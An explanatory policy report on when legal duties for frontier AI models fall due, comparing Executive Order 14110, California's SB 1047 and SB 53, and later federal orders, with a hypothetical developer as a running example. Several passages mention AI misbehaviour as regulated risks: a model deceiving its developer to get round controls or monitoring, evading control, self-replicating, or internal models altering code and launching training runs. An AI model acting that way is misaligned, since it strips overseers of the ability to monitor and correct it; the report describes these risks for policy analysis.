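# When AI rules take effect: duties triggered at training, at release, or throughout a model's life

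## What a trigger is, and the stages at which a rule can attach

Several governments now regulate the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes a chapter on them. California passed its own law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. These laws differ as much in when a company must act as in what it must do.

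A trigger is the event or condition that makes a legal duty fall due. Choosing one for AI rules is difficult because a model passes through many stages. A developer plans it, trains it, uses it internally, releases it and keeps updating it, while other companies build on it or alter it. A duty triggered early gives a regulator warning but little to inspect, since nobody yet knows what the model can do. By a later stage the evidence is better, but the harm may already have happened.

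### The stages of a model's life

During planning, the developer settles the design, gathers data and reserves chips. The model doesn't exist yet, so it can't hurt anyone, and its abilities can only be forecast. But the developer knows roughly how much computation training will use, because it has to budget for it. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), therefore expects companies to estimate the total before the main training run starts.

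That main run is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images or audio. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Once useful weights exist, someone can steal a copy and run it on other machines, outside the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

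The developer still knows little about the model at this point. It can measure the pre-training loss, which shows how well the raw model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength but does not reflect what the next stage adds.

The next stage is post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, alternating this training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. This stage produces the first solid evidence about dangerous abilities, but that evidence depends on how much computation the testers let the model use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated cyberattack, "The Last Ones", that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.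 In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model finished the exercise until it was allowed at least 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). A developer that tests with a small token limit can therefore underestimate its model's abilities.

Internal use often begins before any release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it, where it already does real work. This use can be extensive. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. A company may also have stronger models than it has released. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had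 released, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

At this stage, a model can cause harm before any customer has seen it. Employees can misuse it. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system toward harmful goals, on purpose or through careless instructions. The model can also do damage itself, since internal versions may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs, which public chatbots cannot do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, addresses this kind of risk by including in its list of critical safety incidents a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk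 of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Outsiders know least about this stage. They can learn about a released model from user complaints, news stories and independent research, but they learn almost nothing about an internal one unless the company chooses to disclose it. To help fill this gap, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should see how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power.

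Once a model is released, the public can misuse it too, for fraud, hacking or help with a weapon. The developer can still block a user or withdraw the service if it offers the model through its own interface, but not if it publishes the weights for download. Release also produces information that no earlier test could supply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts this information into data on how companies integrate and use the model, on use within particular applications, and on impacts and incidents.

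After that, developers keep fine-tuning the model and connecting it to new databases, so its abilities grow without another pre-training run. Other companies also adapt it for their own products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original developer may then lose track of the model's effects, particularly if it has published the weights.

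### Who, when and for how long

A rule about AI models has three parts: whom it covers, what event makes a duty fall due, and how long the duty lasts. Legislators can set each part separately, so a law may cover a company months before the company has to do anything.

SB 53, for example, covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must publish a transparency report on the model by the time it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending the model to outside testers mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A company that trains such a model and keeps it in-house is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training, but it does not have to publish a transparency report on that model, however long its staff use it.

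A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

The event and the duration together give four kinds of trigger, and SB 53 happens to contain all of them.

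| Kind of trigger | When it acts | Everyday example | Example in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time trigger | Once, at an event with a date, such as the start of training or release | A permit before building work starts | The transparency report on a new model |
| Continuous duty | For as long as the model or the company stays in scope | A restaurant's duty to keep its kitchen clean | A large developer's duty to comply with its own framework |
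| Change trigger | Again, when someone alters the model beyond a stated amount | A fresh permit for an extension to the house | A transparency report on a substantially modified version |
| Periodic duty | By the calendar | An annual vehicle inspection | The yearly review of the framework |

Incident reporting fits more than one category in the table. The duty to report applies at all times, but each incident sets a separate deadline, which under SB 53 is normally 15 days from discovery.

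Each kind of trigger has its own weakness. A point-in-time trigger gives a regulator a clear date and some leverage on that date, but it applies only once. A continuous duty applies at all times, but it sets no date on which anyone must show that they have complied. A periodic duty is predictable, but the model may have changed a good deal since the last report. A change trigger follows the model most closely, but it works only if someone can say how much change is enough to count.

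### Why laws count computation

Legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, and training compute is the total number of FLOP for the whole training run. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens that total to the distance a car has travelled. If 20,000 chips each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second, together they perform 2 × 10^19 per second and reach 10^26 after five million seconds, or about 58 days.

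Training compute combines a model's size (the number of weights) and the amount of data it learns from, both of which make a model stronger. It is typically proportional to the product of the two, as the European Commission notes, so a single compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for size and data.

The link between compute and ability is empirical. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, model size and data grow together, a pattern described by what they call scaling laws. Success at practical tasks also rises, but less evenly. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Others reply that in many tasks,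 including arithmetic, a nearly correct answer is of little use.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Legislators accept both approximations largely because of timing. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "determination time" for the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can get test results only once the model exists and can count users or harms only after release.

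The measure a law uses to identify models thus limits which triggers it can use. If a law picked out dangerous models by their test scores and required special care with their training data, a developer would get the score only after it had finished with the data. Duties that apply before or during training need a measure that is available by then, and compute is the most practical candidate. Bommasani and colleagues would still use it only as an easy first filter, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

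A model's compute total also depends on which training is counted. Conventional estimates cover only the final pre-training run, so the total stops growing when that run ends. Under SB 53, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, and the EU's measure is cumulative too, so a model that starts below a legal threshold can cross it later. The European Commission therefore tells companies whose first estimate falls below the EU threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

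### A model has no completion date

Unlike a house, a model has no day on which it is finished and ready for inspection. The stages above overlap and repeat, and a developer may be post-training one version while staff use another and customers a third. Developers also shrink models, merge their weights or train a new model on an old one's output, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

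By convention, the European Commission dates a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run, even if smaller experimental runs came earlier. It treats everything the same company later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model's life, so the model has a start date but no completion date.

A legislator can instead choose one visible moment, usually release, and treat the model as finished for legal purposes. This works tolerably for a product with version numbers and paying customers, but badly for a model used inside the company, which can pass from experiment to daily tool without anyone making a decision that looks like deployment. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March its abilities may be substantially different. If the company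 regarded each step as minor, it has no duty to disclose the changes, and its next quarterly summary need not include the underlying test data.

A change trigger is the obvious remedy, but it depends on who decides how large a change must be to count. Under SB 53, each large developer decides this itself and must describe in its own framework how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

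## Executive Order 14110: reporting from the planning of a training run

Two years before California passed SB 53, the federal government tried a reporting duty that began much earlier in a model's life. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an order on AI policy. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain powerful models. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, required these companies to report "on an ongoing basis" on both planned training and training already under way.

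### What developers had to report

A developer had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected the training process from attack. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for such tests, the developer had to report the results of any it had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

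Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These were models with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. A model with these abilities still counted if it had safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

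Nobody can check most of that definition before a model exists. Biden therefore set interim numerical thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. In September 2024 the department proposed slightly different thresholds.

| What the line measures | Interim line, October 2023 | Commerce's proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training of general models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
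| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, on one site, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second and no single-site condition |

At its theoretical peak, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their peak, but one this size could still produce a reportable model within weeks. Companies must obtain hardware before they can train, so the government would learn from a report on a new cluster that a large run was possible, even if the owner had announced no plan for one.

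The interim threshold was worded in the past tense, covering any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, although the reporting duty also covered planned training. Commerce's proposal removed this mismatch by asking each company about runs it was conducting or intended to conduct.

### The proposed quarterly calendar

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS then sought to make this one-time survey routine through a proposed rule published in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

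Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same requirement would apply to new computing clusters above the reporting threshold. Notifications would be due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and the six months would run from the due date, so a notification due on 15 April would have to cover everything planned up to 15 October.

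BIS would reply to the email with detailed questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification, unless BIS granted more time.

Suppose the rule had been in force from January 2025. In March, managers at Larkfield, a hypothetical American company, approve a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, to begin on 1 September and end in mid-December. Larkfield plans to release the model the following March and has no plans for another large run or cluster.

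| Due date | What Larkfield is doing | What it files |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Planning; no model exists | First notification, with plans up to 15 October |
| 15 July 2025 | Preparing data and chips | Second notification, with plans up to 15 January |
| 15 October 2025 | Training | Third notification |
| 15 January 2026 | Fine-tuning the finished model | Fourth notification, because training took place in the last quarter |
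| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Selling the model | Seven quarterly statements that it has no reportable activity |

Larkfield's first filing comes four and a half months before training starts and almost a year before release. The rule attached no duty to the release itself. The company keeps filing because it must confirm for seven more quarters that it has nothing new to report. After seven such statements in a row, it may stop until it plans another large run.

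If Larkfield cancelled the project in May 2025, after its first notification but before training the model, it would still owe seven statements, the last on 15 January 2027.

Quarterly filing also meant that a run could pass the threshold before it was reported. Larkfield might decide on 16 April, the day after a due date, to start a run at once. At the pace of the earlier 20,000-chip example, the run would pass 10^26 in mid-June, a month before the next filing. Any run planned more than about three months ahead would appear in at least one notification before it began. Companies usually have to arrange chips and power long in advance, so most large runs would probably have been reported before they started.

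The draft also left unsettled how to add up training. The order's interim line counted the computing power used to train a model, whereas the draft counted the operations in a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning, it would be over the line only if BIS treated the two as one run. The draft did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, so a company could not halve its total by counting the pair as one.

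BIS's explanation of the rule also differed from the binding text on the seven follow-up quarters. The explanation described the closing statements as confirming that nothing in the last report had changed, so Larkfield would have to tell BIS about new test results or a change in its security during 2026. The binding text required only a statement that the company had no reportable run or cluster. Under that text, Larkfield could send a one-line email each quarter, however much it altered the model, as long as no new run crossed the threshold.

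### Why the government asked so early

The order required reporting from the planning stage partly because of the law that Biden used. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to study whether American industry can support national defence. For that purpose, companies' plans matter as much as their products. In the Federal Register, BIS argued that the government needed to know how many companies were building models covered by the order, planned to build them or had the hardware to do so, so that it could decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model.

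This is a question about supply, which fits a little awkwardly with the order's concern about dangerous models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) connected the two by pointing out that the armed forces cannot depend on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can disable. It also wanted to know about dangerous abilities so that the government could prepare for adversaries who acquired them. BIS put more weight on safety when it announced the rule, calling the reports vital for ensuring that the technology is reliable, can withstand cyberattacks and carries limited risk of misuse.

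Early notice has a practical advantage too. A company's security improvements are most useful before there are any weights to steal, and officials who learn of a training run early have months to prepare tests for the resulting model. The EU AI Act can also require notice before training, but it adds a much longer list of duties.

BIS could ask questions, but neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule let it refuse a run, delay it or attach conditions. If Larkfield's answers had alarmed officials in May, the company could still have started training on 1 September. The reporting duty also did not require developers to test their models, so a developer that had done no red-teaming would have had no results to report. Because the Defense Production Act treats such information as confidential, the public would normally have learned nothing from the reports.

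### Objections, and the comments on the rule

BIS invited comments until 11 October 2024 and asked specifically about the difficulties it expected, including the burden on companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well resourced, and that complying would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It defended the quarterly schedule as a compromise between giving the government timely information and giving companies predictable dates, and it asked for alternatives.

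Secrecy was harder to deal with. A company's plans for its next model are valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and under the rule BIS would have held those of every leading American developer. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked how it should collect and store it. Confidential treatment under the Act limits what officials may publish but doesn't prevent hacking, so the benefit of early notice depended on how well BIS could protect its files.

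Some of the criticism was that the rule would collect too little. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposed broader quarterly reports to give a truer picture of companies' red-teaming and safety practices. It also called for a confidential channel for employees and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. The channel and the registry address a real weakness, because the rule relied almost entirely on what companies chose to disclose about their own plans. Plans leave little outside evidence, so if a developer kept quiet about a planned run, a registry or an employee might be the only way for BIS to find out.

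An agency normally answers comments when it publishes the final version of a rule. BIS never got that far.

### Revocation, and the return to release

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) directed White House advisers to review every action agencies had taken under the rescinded order. Commerce had not finalised its rule, and AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as a proposal. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, which was also a legal basis for the survey and the draft rule.

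Trump did not replace the reporting duty. In December 2025 he signed *Executive Order No. 14365*, which is mainly about limiting state AI laws. It directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The order gave the commission a deadline to consider the matter but imposed none on developers.

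The next order to set a trigger point for frontier models came on 2 June 2026 and placed it close to release. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners are organisations that receive a model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The access period is therefore counted back from a date that the developer chooses, and it never starts if the developer keeps the model in-house. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered a single week would still be within the terms.

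The government identifies covered models through classified tests of their hacking ability rather than by counting training compute, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what score is high enough. This makes an earlier trigger difficult because, although a developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development, there has to be something to test. The 2023 order gave the government early notice of models whose abilities nobody could yet measure, but no access to the models.

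Administration officials disagreed about the timing. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the White House abandoned it two weeks before the signing, after industry complaints of overregulation. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributes the shorter period to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence there. A source told Axios that Sacks had also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory. The final text rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

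A voluntary trigger depends on companies' willingness to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also raises the concern about secrecy that BIS had faced, since sensitive details of several companies' models would again be held in federal systems. Some bills in Congress would instead require evaluation before release.

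By early July 2026, before the agencies had finished designing the voluntary scheme, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with the voluntary approach and suggests that Congress consider how it affects companies' compliance. Companies that saw a competitor forced to suspend access to its model may not feel entirely free to decline a request for early testing.

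Outsiders cannot easily judge how the scheme works in practice. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August 2026 and had no plans to publish it. More than two months later, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the text was still secret, and it remained unclear which models it covered or who had access to it. Conner's full title describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system, although the order says it does not authorise one.

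## California's SB 1047: duties before training begins

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have gone well beyond the quarterly reports that federal officials were designing, by requiring developers of the largest models to have security measures, a shutdown capability and a written safety plan in place before training began. Both houses had passed the final text by the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so none of its duties took effect.

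### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million. Developers would estimate the cost themselves from average cloud prices at the start of training, even if they owned their chips, so they would know before a run began whether the bill applied to it.

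A model had to meet both the compute and dollar thresholds, so coverage depended on the price of computing. At $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the price halved, a model would need more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could revise the compute threshold every year, but not the dollar threshold, which changed only with inflation. As computing became cheaper, the agency could exempt more models by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have added few.

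The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) acknowledged in its June analysis of the bill that legislators might one day have to change the cost threshold themselves. It also estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the compute needed for the bill to cover them, so the bill was aimed mainly at models nobody had built yet.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm where the model gave only help that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

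### When a fine-tuned model counted as a new one

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become a developer itself if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The fine-tuned model would have counted as a new covered model, so the company would have had to meet the pre-training duties before it started fine-tuning.

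Suppose computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, and Larkfield, the hypothetical company from the federal example, trains its model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million. It then licenses the weights to two customers. A drug company fine-tunes its copy with 4 × 10^25 operations for $40 million. This passes both the compute and cost thresholds for fine-tuning, so the drug company needs its own safety plan, security measures and a way to shut the model down. A legal-software company fine-tunes its copy with 2 × 10^25 operations for $20 million. This passes the cost threshold but not the compute threshold, so its version is only a "covered model derivative" and the company has none of a developer's duties. Larkfield has to consider such derivatives when it tests its own model and designs its safeguards.

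Most fine-tuning costs far less than either example. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the bill from its supporters' side, states that anyone spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning has no obligations. The final text went further, perhaps by accident. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy altered for $50,000 would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. The version the Assembly committee analysed in June had no cost condition. Larkfield's safety plan would still have had to address cheap alterations, because a separate clause required the plan to explain how its tests dealt with changes made after training.

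An earlier draft set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute. That would be 5 × 10^25 operations for Larkfield's model and 2.5 × 10^26 for a model trained with 10^27. The fixed threshold is 30% of the compute of the smallest covered model but only 3% of that of a 10^27 model. A fixed threshold is easier to apply, since a fine-tuner doesn't need to know how much compute the original developer used, but it becomes stricter in relative terms as models grow. The EU later chose a relative test. In a July letter proposing changes to the bill, Anthropic (2024) suggested a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For Larkfield's model, that would have been $20 million.

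The Assembly committee had a more basic doubt. The original developer would remain responsible for versions of its model that others had altered a great deal, and the committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee their safety. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 had been trained on about 13 trillion, 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures that the committee treated with caution.

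The definition also didn't require the fine-tuner to be a different company. If Larkfield used 4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning on its own finished model, it might have created a second covered model, with a second set of duties due before that work began.

### What fell due, and when

| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut it down promptly; write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol; put senior staff in charge of compliance |
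| Before putting the model to use or releasing it | Assess whether it could cause critical harm; record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them; take reasonable care over safeguards and over tracing the model's actions back to it |
| Every year | Review the protocol and safeguards; hire an independent auditor, from 2026; send the state Attorney General a signed statement of compliance while the model remained in use |
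| After a safety incident | Report it to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it |

Some of the duties listed under "before training" continued after training began. The developer had to follow the protocol as written, review it annually and publish an updated version within 30 days of any material change. The start of training therefore triggered continuous and periodic duties.

The second stage could begin before release, because the developer had to complete its assessment before using the model for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. Larkfield finishes training in mid-December and plans to release its model in March. If its engineers wanted to use the model in January to write the company's software, the assessment would be due before they started, and the first compliance statement no more than 30 days after. The bill thus covered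 internal use, which the transparency report in SB 53 does not.

The developer could not use or release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No official had to approve the decision. The developer judged the risk itself and might later have to defend that judgment to an auditor or a court.

The bill also gave the state a source of information besides the developer. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether those customers intended to train one, and give the Attorney General records on request. Biden's order had relied much more on developers to disclose their own plans.

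The pre-training duties applied before a company began to train a covered model, but the bill had no provision for a training run that a company planned below the thresholds and later extended past them. By then the company would already have missed the deadline for its protocol.

### Promising safety before there is a model to test

The objection that a developer could not honestly meet a duty before training was strongest against the early drafts, which contained a "limited duty exemption". Under this exemption, a developer could escape most of the bill by determining in advance that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because a developer had to train the model to test it, but could not start training until it had made the determination. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a think tank, similarly objected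 that developers would have to rule out misuse "even before training begins".

The Assembly committee accepted much of this criticism and removed the exemption. Every covered developer then had to write a protocol, but none had to certify an untrained model as harmless. The standard also became softer, because the June version called for "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model, while the final text required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Reasonable care means doing what a sensible person would have done in the same position, so a developer could meet the standard and still be wrong about the model.

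The remaining duty was to plan. Before its run started on 1 September, Larkfield could not have known whether its model would be able to help someone make a pathogen, but it could have written down how it would test for that ability, who would judge the results, what findings would make it shut the model down and how it would change the plan if new dangers appeared. The bill required this protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

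Anthropic had argued in July that even this went too far, because training runs can last for months and a company cannot sensibly describe every later test in reproducible detail before training starts. The June version had required the protocol to identify specific tests that would be sufficient. The final text instead required a testing procedure, with repeatable detail only for the tests run before use or release. This largely answers the complaint, but developers could still write vague protocols and fill them in once they knew the results.

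### Harm before release, and rules before harm

Supporters wanted duties this early because theft or internal misuse can do damage before a model reaches customers. A shutdown procedure is also of little use if the company invents it during an emergency. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that rules that wait for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late.

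Anthropic shared the concern but disagreed about the remedy. In its July letter, it argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so officials might entrench bad ones by enforcing particular practices before any harm occurred. Its own experience supported this, since its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted developers to publish protocols of their own design and to share liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe.

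The legislature adopted part of this approach. Under the final bill, a developer could be fined for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for Larkfield. A developer that trained without a protocol but harmed nobody would have risked a court order rather than a fine. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek such orders before any harm. The amendments made the pre-training duties easier to accept but weakened them as a way to prevent harm, because fines required harm or an imminent threat of it.

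### Open models

The Chamber of Commerce objected that developers who publish their models' weights could not shut down copies on other people's computers and might be liable for uses they could not control. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the venture capital firm a16z had warned the bill would "stifle open-source AI". Wiener replied in a public letter that a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator had made inaccurate and inflammatory claims about the bill. He also told Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, that he supported open source and that existing law already allowed people to sue AI developers.

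The shutdown requirement in SB 1047's final text covered only the training run and the copies a developer controlled. This answered the objection that developers could not shut down published copies on other people's machines.

The objection about liability was stronger. The bill required developers to take reasonable care over safeguards for derivatives too, and it prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause critical harm. A developer planning to publish its weights would have had to consider that strangers could remove its safeguards, and might have kept the model closed. Supporters could reply that this would happen only to a model costing more than $100 million whose altered copies posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Discouraging publication of such models was arguably the purpose of the bill.

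### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He questioned whether the state should regulate models based on cost and compute or judge their actual risks regardless of size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill did nothing about smaller models except protect employees who reported dangers in any of a covered developer's models.

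Newsom also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He argued that it therefore imposed strict standards on large models even when they performed basic functions.

Newsom's two objections call for different changes, one extending the law to smaller models and the other exempting harmless uses of large ones. A law based on the setting in which a model is used would struggle to impose duties before training, because the setting, unlike compute, is usually known only after release. It would also miss theft of the weights during development. Some of the bill's critical harms fit such a law poorly, since someone seeking help with a biological weapon could use an ordinary chatbot at home. Newsom's veto message did not discuss whether duties should begin before training, although he agreed that California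 should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of powerful companies, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on new rules. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024).

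When the group reported in June 2025, there was new evidence for both sides. Bommasani and colleagues found that developers were making models more capable by using more compute when the models answer, as well as during training. That made training compute a less reliable measure of danger, as Newsom had suspected. But there was also more evidence that models could help novices with weapons, which supported Wiener's case for acting early. The group endorsed no particular bill. SB 53, the narrower law that followed that September, made the report on each new model due at release.

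## California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws: duties at release

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits much of the vetoed bill, including its requirements for safety procedures before training, a shutdown capability and yearly audits. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information. A large developer must publish an explanation of how it manages catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each model by the day of release. The Act does not ban the release of a dangerous model or require official approval before release.

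SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

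### When a company comes under the Act

The Act sorts companies by compute and by revenue, and the two tests take effect on different dates.

SB 53 can cover a company from the first day of training because it counts the computing power the company intends to use as well as what it has already used. A company that plans a smaller run and later extends it comes under the Act when its plan changes. Under SB 1047, that company would have missed a deadline, but SB 53 requires nothing before training begins.

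The definition also covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no end date. Larkfield, the hypothetical company from the earlier examples, finished its 2 × 10^26 run in December 2025, so it became a frontier developer when the Act took effect in January. It would remain one even if it withdrew the model and never trained another. That would be a small burden, since most duties are triggered only by a release or an incident.

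Because later training counts toward the total, a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold. The federal draft rule had left this case unclear. If the developer released the model before the reinforcement learning, that version was not a frontier model. The Act does not address this situation, but the sensible reading is that the improved version is a new frontier model and needs a transparency report when it is released.

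The Act is less clear about what happens when one company fine-tunes another's model. Larkfield's customer, the drug company, used 4 × 10^25 operations on its copy, bringing the copy's total to 2.4 × 10^26 with the original run included. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the drug company used less than the 10^26 threshold. On that reading it has no duties under the Act, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to write its own safety plan.

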